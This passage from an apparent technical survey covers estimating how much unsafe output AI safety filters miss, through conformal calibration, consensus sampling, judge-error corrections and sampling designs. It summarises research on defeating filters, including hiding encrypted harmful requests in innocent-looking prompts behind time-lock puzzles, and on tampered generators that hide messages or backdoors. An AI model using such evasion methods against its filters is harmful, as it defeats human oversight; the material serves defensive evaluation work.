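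Several groups have used similar methods on text, but often to bound something other than misses. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) controls false positives when language models screen emails for phishing and similar threats. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, calibration cut the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but raised the miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets several thresholds at once, for example on unsafety and uncertainty. Its constraints limit the expected burden of intervening, such as the inconvenience of a refusal, so a filter that never intervened would satisfy all of them. The method is designed to deliver the best responses possible within those limits, but it doesn't guarantee how safe they will be.

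*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a system that checks a response one claim at a time and rewrites any claim that a guard model flags. It defines the risk of a response as the probability the guard model assigns to its being unsafe, so an unsafe response that the guard scores at 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the certified risk. As with steering by a barrier function, the guarantee covers only the unsafe content that the classifier recognises.

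*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to bounding real harm because it treats human ratings as the truth. For each calibration prompt, the generator produces several candidates and people rate their toxicity. The method chooses the loosest cut-off on a machine toxicity score that keeps the human-rated toxicity of accepted candidates below a limit, with a chosen level of confidence. The limit can apply to the average over the worst few per cent of prompts, so harmless prompts can't offset a few terrible answers.

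The guarantee holds however badly the machine score agrees with people, although the proof requires the number of labelled prompts to grow without limit. It applies to the worst accepted candidate for each prompt, so it also covers a system that delivers the candidate with the lowest risk score. Calibrating the whole procedure avoids having to derive the miss rate over many tries from the rate for single tries. A stricter limit makes the system generate more candidates or refuse more often.

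If the prompts change over time, a fixed threshold can lose its guarantee. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a threshold that changes over time, and tests it on responses that gradually become more toxic. The test used the toxicity scorer Detoxify in place of human raters, and a version of Detoxify retrained on biased data as the filter. A live system would need people to keep rating new responses.

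### Outputs that no efficient filter can recognise

A conformal threshold works for one generator and one source of prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if certain kinds of cryptography are secure, no efficient filter can work for every generator.

Their main result is about filters that check prompts. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ways, and a program that writes such prompts chooses among them at random. An attacker can replace those random choices with an encrypted harmful request. Because good encryption looks random, the result reads like any other innocent prompt. A generator designed for the purpose can recover the encrypted request from the wording, decrypt it and carry it out.

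To stop the filter from doing the same, the attacker uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard version, solving it means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but cryptographers believe everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. The attacker sets the number of squarings so that the generator has time to finish them but a filter that runs for much less time doesn't.

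If the attacker and the generator share a secret key, the result extends to any filter that runs in polynomial time, which covers practically all usable filters. This version assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. A version in which the generator has a public key relies on public-key encryption.

For output filters, Ball and colleagues show that any language model has a harmful counterpart whose outputs no efficient filter can tell apart from the original's, even if the filter runs longer than the generator. They define an output as harmful if it contains a hidden time-lock puzzle with a harmful solution. A filter that caught 99% of these outputs would also flag about 99% of the original model's safe outputs. A conformal threshold would still meet its target, but only by blocking almost all outputs.

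These theorems prove that such generators exist but don't show that anyone is likely to use one. The proofs therefore give no information about the β of a real classifier on the outputs of an ordinary model. Ball and colleagues call the behaviour of their constructed models contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

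They also conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. That follows if "safety" means a guarantee for every generator, but an external filter can still greatly reduce the unsafe outputs of a particular one. The result on prompt filters also assumes that the filter can't inspect the generator's internals, so it does not rule out a probe that reads the generator's activations after the generator has decrypted the request.

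### A guarantee that needs no classifier

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, get round the problem of recognising unsafe outputs by comparing several generators. They assume that at least s of k generators are safe, without knowing which ones. In each round, the system picks a generator at random, draws an output from it and computes the probability that each of the k generators would have produced that output. It accepts the output with probability

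(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it refuses.

For example, suppose two of three generators are safe. The third has been tampered with and produces a certain harmful output 10% of the time, while each safe one produces it once in 100,000. When this output comes up, the system accepts it about 0.03% of the time. The overall chance of delivering it in any one round is one in 100,000, the same as for a safe generator.

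The chance of delivering a given output in one round equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the generators assign to it, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest generators. Summed over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds, this bounds the risk at R times the average risk of the s safest generators. The bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to write a policy or train a classifier.

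However, the system may refuse often if the safe generators seldom agree. Suppose two of three generators are safe and their output distributions overlap by 20%. The chance of a refusal after R rounds is then at most 0.9^R. Keeping this bound below 10% takes 22 rounds, which allows up to 22 times the safe generators' risk. For long texts, even two harmless language models may have almost no overlap, because they word things differently. Kalai and colleagues regard this as a central limitation and expect the method to work better for short or tightly constrained answers.

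An experiment tested consensus sampling on image generation with three sources, one of which had been tampered with to hide a fictitious credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would deliver a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling delivered none across 30 prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because both ordinary sources used the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the tampered source assigned its own images a probability of 1, which made them easy to detect.

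The bound is useful only if the safe generators very rarely produce unsafe outputs for the given prompt. If each of them does so 5% of the time, 20 rounds bring the bound to 100%. The method is therefore suited to protecting against hidden messages and planted backdoors, because an untampered model would almost never produce the same outputs by chance. It offers much less protection against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

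## Measuring false negatives with labelled outputs and imperfect judges

To estimate β, a developer collects outputs that people have labelled unsafe, runs the classifier on them and measures the share it accepts. The developer can estimate α in the same way from outputs labelled safe. The estimate of β depends on where the unsafe outputs came from, how many there are and whether their labels are right. If the labels come from a judge instead of people, the judge's errors also affect the estimate.

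### Where the unsafe examples come from

The filter's log of flagged outputs cannot be used to estimate β, because the classifier caught everything in it and the estimate would be zero. The examples have to come from another source, such as the generator's unfiltered outputs, paid attackers or another model, and each source over-represents some kinds of harm.

Kramár and colleagues measured how much the source matters by testing classifiers for cyberattack requests on five separate sets of harmful prompts. These classifiers check prompts, but the same problem arises with outputs. The table gives the miss rates of the probe they selected for further experiments and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a classifier.

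| Harmful prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Short, with known jailbreaks applied | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Short, rewritten as stories by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The two classifiers would score equally on a test of short prompts alone. If half the test prompts were short and half were conversations, the probe would have a β of 17.4% and Flash 11.0%. If known jailbreaks replaced the conversations, the probe would have the lower β, at 5.5% against Flash's 8.7%. The probe's weak spots did not simply match the gaps in its training data, which included harmful conversations but no very long prompts.

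The false positive rate varies just as much. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions and 11.5% of harmless cybersecurity conversations.

A developer who wants a single β has to weight each source by how often it will occur in use. This average works for accidental harm, but attackers can switch to whatever gets through most often, so the 42.5% is more informative than any average for deliberate attacks.

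### Testing image classifiers

Image researchers often report how often a classifier agrees with people, which differs from its miss rate. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) needed a classifier to label tens of thousands of generated images. To choose one, they had two people independently label a random sample of 400 images as safe or unsafe. The two labellers had a kappa of 0.786, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and they resolved their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion safety checker matched the final labels on 59.0% of the images, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and the Moderation API on 89.2%.

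The best of the three therefore made about 43 errors, but Leng and colleagues do not report how many were misses. If 120 of the 400 images were unsafe, the false negative rate β could be anything from zero to 36%. These figures are enough to choose between the classifiers, but not to estimate how many unsafe images the chosen one would let through.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports misses and false alarms separately. It covers images that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as a forged record or a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure. It tests detectors on 500 generated images that human reviewers confirmed as harmful and on 200 harmless images of the same types.

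| Detector | Harmful images missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 98.4% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 94.4% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 85.4% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 79.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, prompt and image | 57.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 56.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 37.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 checking separate conditions | 9.2% | 0% |

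ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at nearly the same rate, so its verdicts provided almost no information about this kind of harm. Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful images when it was also given the prompt.

Several of these detectors were built to recognise nudity, violence and similar content, so many of the misses may not be errors under the policies they were trained on, but they still matter to a developer whose policy prohibits forged documents. For each of the benchmark's five harmful functions, the method in the last row checks whether the image has relevant content, does substantive harm and supports that harm visually. Zhu and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark around these functions, so the method's lead may be smaller on images that someone else collected.

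### How many examples rare misses need

A classifier that catches every unsafe example in a test may still have a β well above zero. If the examples are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − β)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of β at which this chance drops to 5%:

β = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A classifier that catches all of 100 unsafe examples could therefore still have a β of up to 3%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples. The same rule applies to false alarms. The zeros in the last column of the table above each come from 200 harmless images, so the true α could be as high as 1.5%.

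The Redwood story filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets, or 0.08%. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.01% to 0.30%, about a thirtyfold range. If the true rate were at the lower end, a test of this size would produce two or more misses only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, the test would produce two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The textbook shortcut, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.03% to 0.19%, which includes impossible negative rates and leaves out plausible rates above 0.19%.

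Intervals this wide make it very hard to show that a classifier has improved. Suppose a new version halves β from 0.08% to 0.04%. A developer who tests the two versions on separate samples needs about 59,000 unsafe examples for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. When 2.4% of outputs are unsafe, as in the story experiment, the developer must label about 2.4 million outputs to find 59,000 unsafe ones.

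All these figures assume independent examples, but test sets often contain many variants of the same request. For example, Kramár and colleagues made their set of known jailbreaks by applying each jailbreak to every harmful prompt in the short test set. Suppose a test contains 100 requests in 20 variants each, and the correlation between errors on variants of the same request is 0.5. The 2,000 examples then carry about as much information as 190 independent ones. If the classifier catches them all, the upper bound on β is about 1.6% instead of 0.15%.

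### Errors in the labels

When real misses are rare, a few wrong labels can account for most of the apparent ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a review of 1,420 of the classifier's apparent failures on public benchmarks, which classed 731 as wrong labels, 648 as real errors and 41 as ambiguous. For instance, the benchmarks had labelled requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination as harmful. Wrong labels explained 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's measured false negative rate from 0.095 to 0.031.

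Many of the corrections look right, but the developers rechecked only disagreements between the classifier and the benchmark. Rechecking an apparent miss can only remove it from the count or leave it there. If the benchmark wrongly labelled a prompt safe and the classifier also accepted it, that real miss is never reviewed. The procedure therefore biases β downwards.

A few such prompts could undo much of the correction. On a benchmark with 2,000 prompts labelled harmful and 8,000 labelled safe, a classifier with HaloGuard's original error rates would appear to miss 190 harmful prompts. If a review finds that 130 of those are harmless, 60 misses remain among 1,870 harmful prompts, so β is 3.2%. The classifier would also accept 7,656 of the prompts labelled safe. If 1% of these are harmful, there are 77 more misses, and β is 7.0%.

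To correct for this, reviewers would also have to recheck a random sample of the agreements without knowing the classifier's verdict. The sample has to be large. If they checked 500 of the 7,656 accepted prompts and found nothing harmful, up to 0.6% of the accepted prompts (46) could still be harmful, which would put β at 5.5%.

HaloGuard's developers left unreviewed and ambiguous failures in the count, so their corrected rates are conservative, as they say, but only in how they treat failures. The reviewers judged each prompt by HaloGuard's own written policy, which the developers had also used to generate its training data. The corrected rates therefore leave out any harm that the policy overlooks, and a developer with a different policy can't simply adopt them.

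The published rate of 3.1% may also partly reflect how the developers averaged over benchmarks. In one of the two rounds of testing that supplied the failures, the review covered 74% of the apparent misses. Reclassifying 77% of those would lower a single pooled rate from 9.5% to only about 4.3%.

### Correcting a judge's count

People can't label millions of outputs, so developers often have a judge label them. The judge makes mistakes, so the share of outputs it flags can differ from the share that is unsafe. If the judge's error rates are known, developers can use them to estimate the unsafe share from the flagged share.

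Let θ be the true unsafe share of a set of outputs and p the share that the judge flags. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsafe outputs it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of safe outputs it passes. The flags consist of unsafe outputs that the judge catches and safe ones that it flags by mistake:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

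This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator is Youden's index J, calculated for the judge instead of the filter.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.99. If it flags 10% of outputs, the estimated unsafe share is 0.09/0.84, or 10.7%. If it flags only 0.5%, the estimate is −0.005/0.84, or −0.6%, which is impossible. The estimate is negative because this judge should flag about 1% of outputs by mistake even when all of them are safe.

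The most likely explanation is that the specificity figure is wrong for these outputs. If the true specificity is 0.996, the estimate becomes 0.12%, and if it is 0.999, the estimate becomes 0.47%. Rounding a negative estimate up to zero would hide the problem and lead the developer to report no unsafe outputs. When unsafe outputs are this rare, the developer needs to know the specificity to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which takes about 38,000 human-labelled safe outputs if the specificity is near 0.99.

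The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails when a judge flags nothing, because with p = 0 the estimate can't be above zero for any judge better than chance. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a customer service agent that takes food and drink orders, so its evidence concerns quality, not safety. A language model judged the agent's conversations, and an automatic check was meant to stop faulty versions from shipping. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems that human reviewers had confirmed. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, although the reviewers found 23 separate defects.

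The judge's notes had recorded many of the defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes described a problem with the customer's cart or with confirming the order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The automatic check didn't use the scores, because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A developer therefore has to measure sensitivity on the verdict that enters the count, since the judge's notes would have given a figure far too high for the system as a whole.

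Human reviewers also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations for defects. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, and they agreed on 8. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect. If reviewers who label outputs for a safety test overlook harm this often, some of the classifier's false negatives will not be counted.

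### Combining human and judge labels

Newer estimators need human labels on some of the outputs and judge labels on all of them. The simplest is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It starts with the share that the judge flags in the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled set. If the judge flags 3% of the large set, and 2.5% of the human-labelled set where people found 1%, the estimate is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

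estimate = human unsafe share + λ × (judge's share in the large set − judge's share in the labelled set)

λ controls how much weight the judge's labels get. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula has no such safeguard, because it divides by J and so magnifies every error as J approaches zero.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ and full maximum likelihood are both as precise as any standard estimator can be. Plain PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen last. They also estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average 90% interval was 0.76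 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.27 to 0.30 for the best methods.

However, the judges added little in that test. Each estimate had only 41 to 49 human labels, and an ordinary 90% interval from those labels alone would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

Even a strong judge helps less when unsafe outputs are rare. By Chen and colleagues' formula, a very large set of judge labels reduces the variance of the estimate by at most the fraction

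θ(1 − θ)J² / (p(1 − p))

For the judge with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.99, the variance reduction is 72% if half the outputs are unsafe, equivalent to having 3.6 times as many human labels. If only 0.5% are unsafe, the reduction drops to 25% because most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and the benefit is equivalent to having a third more human labels. Raising the specificity to 0.999 would increase the reduction to 69% in that case. Chen and colleagues' simulations covered only unsafe shares from 10% to 90%, so they don't show how well the intervals work for rare misses.

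When human labels are scarce, restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range can also improve the estimate of the unsafe share. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the unsafe share and the judge's error rates together, but keep each error rate within a range that the human labels support. For example, if the judge caught 34 of 40 human-labelled unsafe outputs, the method keeps the judge's estimated sensitivity between roughly 77% and 90%. This reduces random variation, but biases the estimate if the true value lies outside that range. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

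All of these methods require the human-labelled outputs to resemble the rest. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when a developer measures a judge's error rates once and reuses them. One of the judges, Mistral Large, marked biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

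Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A small difference isn't enough to make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared Rogan–Gladen estimate still put one model 9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Judging outputs that a filter has accepted

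This problem is severe with safety filters. To measure the unsafe share after filtering, a developer will run the judge on the outputs the filter accepted. Every unsafe output among them has already got past one classifier, and the judge is often a similar model, so its sensitivity on these outputs can be far lower than on unsafe outputs in general.

If the judge also misses a fraction c of the filter's misses, its sensitivity on accepted outputs is 1 − c. Yang tested two language models on AI agents' actions. If one of them judged the actions that the other had accepted, its sensitivity would drop from 89.5% to 51%.

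Suppose a filter misses 100 unsafe outputs, and a judge with an overall sensitivity of 85% flags 50 of them and makes no false alarms. Dividing 50 by 0.85 gives an estimate of 59 misses, which is 41 too few. The correct divisor is 0.5, the judge's sensitivity on the outputs the filter missed, but estimating it requires labelled examples of those misses, which are scarce. If the developer has 20 such examples and the judge flags 10, the 95% interval for this sensitivity is 27% to 73%. The estimated number of misses then ranges from about 69 to 184.

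Specificity shifts too, usually upward, because the filter has already removed many of the safe outputs that a similar judge would flag by mistake. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 on unfiltered outputs might reach 0.998 on accepted ones. A developer who still uses 0.99 would subtract more false alarms than the judge raised, which is one way to get the negative estimate in the earlier example.

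There is little direct evidence on how judges perform on a filter's misses, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines the opposite selection, responses that a judge had flagged rather than passed. The study attacked four language models and collected 6,642 responses that the judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. Human raters considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, so nearly four in five of the judge's flags in this sample were wrong. The paper gives 78% for that count, but it also reports that ratings became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits 22%.

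The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of which the human raters had labelled harmful. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. For one judge, JailJudge, they also measured the area under the ROC curve (0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking) on one model's responses. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

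These results show that other judges may add very little on cases that one judge has already selected. The unsafe outputs that a filter accepts have also been selected by one classifier, though the drop in accuracy may not be the same size. The results don't show that judges perform at chance on all responses, because StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, which make up most responses to attacks and which judges handle easily. The study also doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed.

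The selection also inflated the apparent success of some attacks. One of them, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. A judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless response in 1,000 would still produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts, enough to make almost every request look like a success. In one comparison, multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision moved Best-of-N from the highest rate to the lowest. This adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the judge missed.

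### Scoring a filter with its own classifier

If the judge is the same classifier as the filter, with the same threshold, c is 1 and the judge's sensitivity on accepted outputs is zero. The evaluation will therefore show no unsafe outputs getting through, however many the filter missed. Retraining the classifier on new data or changing its threshold makes this circularity less obvious, but the two versions will probably still share many misses.

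Leng and colleagues avoided this when they tested image generators behind a filter. They blocked the images that the classifier NSFW-detector flagged, then scored the rest with the Moderation API. They counted blocked images as safe, so the unsafe share after filtering in the table below is uβ, the risk under refuse on flag. Dividing it by the unsafe share before filtering gives the filter's β, as measured with the Moderation API. All four generators received the same long, detailed prompts designed to produce unsafe images.

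| Generator | Unsafe before filtering | Unsafe after filtering | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28.0% | 19.0% | 68% |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 20.0% | 15.0% | 75% |
| Janus Pro | 61.3% | 44.3% | 72% |
| TokenFlow | 30.0% | 30.0% | 100% |

If NSFW-detector had also been used to judge the images that passed its own filter, the third column would have been all zeros. The filter made no visible difference for TokenFlow. Leng and colleagues mention elsewhere that this model can't produce sexually explicit images, so its unsafe images must have been of other kinds, which NSFW-detector may not recognise.

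The implied β values depend on the Moderation API's own errors. If it labels some harmless images unsafe and NSFW-detector rightly accepts them, the filter looks worse than it is. If both classifiers miss the same unsafe images, the filter looks better. The 89.2% agreement with people doesn't show which effect is larger, because it was measured on a sample of all generated images, not just those NSFW-detector had accepted.

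## Estimating how much unsafe output gets through in use

The unsafe outputs that a live system's filter misses are mixed in with the many outputs it accepts, most of which are safe. To estimate how many unsafe outputs reached users, a developer has to label a sample of the accepted ones. The number of labels needed depends on how rare the misses are and how the developer picks the sample.

### What flagged outputs can't show

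Reviewers usually see only the outputs that the classifier flagged. Labelling these lets them measure precision, the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, but not recall, the share of unsafe outputs that are flagged (1 − β). In the introductory table, 45 of the 64 flagged outputs are unsafe, a precision of 70%. With those same flags, recall would be 90% if the classifier had missed 5 unsafe outputs and 8% if it had missed 500.

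Let A be the number of accepted outputs, p the unsafe share after filtering, and T the number of flagged outputs that reviewers confirm as unsafe. The number of misses is then A × p, and

recall = T / (T + Ap)

Reviewing flags gives T, but only labels on accepted outputs can give p.

User reports are a poor guide to how much unsafe output gets through. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the amount of violating content that people saw on the image-sharing site Pinterest. One reason is that people rarely report content they were looking for, and someone who has just talked a chatbot into a harmful answer is probably even less likely to report it.

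Audits that depend on an alarm have a similar blind spot. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a monitor that audits a safety classifier, 300 labels at a time, when it detects signs of drift. If no alarm goes off, no labels are collected, so nobody can confirm that the classifier still works.

### Simple random sampling

The simplest method is to label n accepted outputs chosen at random. If x of them are unsafe, the estimate and its standard error are

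p̂ = x/n and SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, aim for an estimate within 20% of the true value, with 95% confidence. If a fraction p of accepted outputs is unsafe, this takes about 96(1 − p)/p labels. That is about 9,500 labels if 1% of accepted outputs are unsafe, 96,000 if 0.1% are, and 9.6 million if 0.001% are.

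### Stratified sampling

A developer can save labels by dividing the accepted outputs into groups, or strata, according to their classifier scores, and sampling each group separately. If group h contains A_h outputs and a share p̂_h of its labelled outputs are unsafe, the overall estimate is

p̂ = Σ (A_h / A) × p̂_h

This estimate is unbiased even when the scores are poor, because people assign the labels and each group is weighted by its size. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise.

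Suppose a filter accepts 1,000,000 outputs, of which 10,000 score near the threshold. The developer labels those 10,000 and finds that 2% are unsafe, or 200 misses. The developer also labels 1,000 of the other 990,000 and finds nothing unsafe. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of that group could be unsafe, or about 2,970 misses. If reviewers have confirmed 1,800 unsafe outputs among those the filter flagged, recall is 90% if the 200 misses are the only ones, but 36% if there are 2,970 more.

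Sampling near the threshold finds the most misses per label, but it can't narrow this range because it doesn't limit how many confident misses there could be. Even if the developer labels all 10,000 borderline outputs, the limit stays at 2,970. To bring it down to 200, the developer would have to label about 14,850 outputs from the large group and find nothing unsafe.

The most precise way to divide a fixed number of labels is to give each group a number proportional to

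A_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

Suppose 99 of the 990,000 outputs in the clearly safe group are unsafe. An output in this group is 200 times less likely to be unsafe than a borderline one, but the group is so large that the formula still assigns it 88% of the labels. With this split, the developer needs 57% fewer labels than with simple random sampling.

The formula requires the share of unsafe outputs in each group, which is what the developer is trying to estimate, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample from each group. If a group's pilot sample contained no unsafe outputs, its estimated share would be zero and the formula would assign it no further labels. They prevent this by adding one imaginary unsafe output and one imaginary safe one to each group's pilot results.

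### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses no groups. It gives each accepted output its own chance of selection, usually higher for higher scores, and then corrects for those chances. If q_i is the probability that a single draw picks output i, and z_i is 1 if that output is unsafe and 0 if not, the estimate from n draws is

p̂ = (1 / (nA)) × Σ z_i / q_i

The estimate gives more weight to sampled unsafe outputs that the sampler was less likely to pick. It is unbiased as long as every unsafe output has some chance of being picked.

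An unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time. In the example with 200 borderline misses and 99 confident ones, suppose the sampler is 50 times likelier to pick a borderline output than one the classifier scored as clearly safe. With 2,000 labels, it will find about 13 borderline misses, each counted as 15 in the estimate. A confident miss would count as 745, but there is an 88% chance that the sample contains none. The developer would then usually estimate about 200 misses when there are 299, and occasionally 900 or more. In the usual case, the margin of error would also be too small, because it would be calculated from a sample with no confident misses.

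### Evidence from online platforms

The best evidence on these designs comes from platforms that moderate users' posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that these indicators should be precision and recall, and they illustrate why with a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. The filter was nearly 95% accurate on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 6% of them toxic, but its recall was only 33%.

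Wei and colleagues then simulated estimating how many of the comments that passed the filter were toxic. The true share was 4.1%. The best stratified designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling, and the worst saved none. They recommend groups of equal size and a pilot sample. The simulation favoured stratification because they grouped the comments with a trained language model that recognised toxicity far better than the keyword filter did. A developer who already filters with the best available classifier has no better model to group outputs with.

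A case study of Reddit estimated how many personal attacks remained visible in six communities in December 2022. It used 400 labelled comments from each community, 50 from each of eight score groups. The table shows three of the communities. The last two columns give the number of labels needed for a margin of 20%.

| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Recall | Labels, random | Labels, stratified |
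|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 9.9% | 1,401 | 1,033 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 18.2% | 2,567 | 1,488 |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 83.6% | 7,591 | 5,027 |

Stratification reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42% across all six communities, even though the model that scored the comments was trained on a different community. The recall figures are upper bounds because Wei and colleagues couldn't see the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly identified attack. The moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many comments for being off topic, which inflates that community's figure. All the recall figures include removals by human moderators, so none of them measures an automated filter alone.

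The published margins of error look too small. Wei and colleagues report a margin of 0.25 percentage points on the 1.5% for r/legaladvice, which corresponds to 6 attacks in 400 labelled comments. Their planning figures imply a margin of about 0.9 points for that many labels. Recall could then be anywhere from 76% to 93%, compared with the published 81% to 86%.

Pinterest has used importance sampling every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues measure prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content, so a post seen a thousand times counts a thousand times. They give each post a sampling weight of

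views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. Posts without a score get the day's median. A language model labels the sample, which ranges from 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day depending on the policy.

Adding the risk score to sampling by views raised the proportion of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4 in three policy areas. The number of labels needed probably falls by a smaller factor. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, the score raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower, about the same improvement as collecting 3.4 times as many labels. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the violating share to 20%, but the interval became 2.9 times wider than with the ordinary score because a few posts with very low scores and very large weights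 dominated each estimate.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated an outdated risk score. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval widened by 63%. Labeller errors distort the estimate more. If 0.1% of views are violating and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, the measured prevalence is nearly double the true value, so the corrections for judge errors described earlier matter here too.

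### Combining strata with importance weights

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine the two methods in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide the outputs into groups, allocate labels to each group in proportion to its size, and use importance sampling within each group. The table shows how many times as many labels random sampling would need to reach the same average squared error.

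| Task (classifier's error rate) | Labels | Strata only | Importance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business data (0.44%) | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Private business data (0.44%) | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits (1.0%) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer data (2.5%) | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The combination did best in most of their comparisons, and it improved the breast cancer estimate, where importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random. On a smaller set of digits, however, the combination reached only 2.2, while importance sampling alone reached 3.4. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove exact conditions for an improvement, but these depend on error rates within each group, which a developer doesn't know before labelling.

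Their method allocates labels in proportion to group size, which would work badly with the score groups in the million-output example. The borderline group holds 1% of the outputs, so it would get 20 of 2,000 labels, and on average only 0.4 of those would be unsafe. In their experiments, they formed groups from other information, such as the predicted class. They also measured all types of error on general classification tasks, so the savings may not carry over to a safety filter's misses.

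### What carries over to generated content

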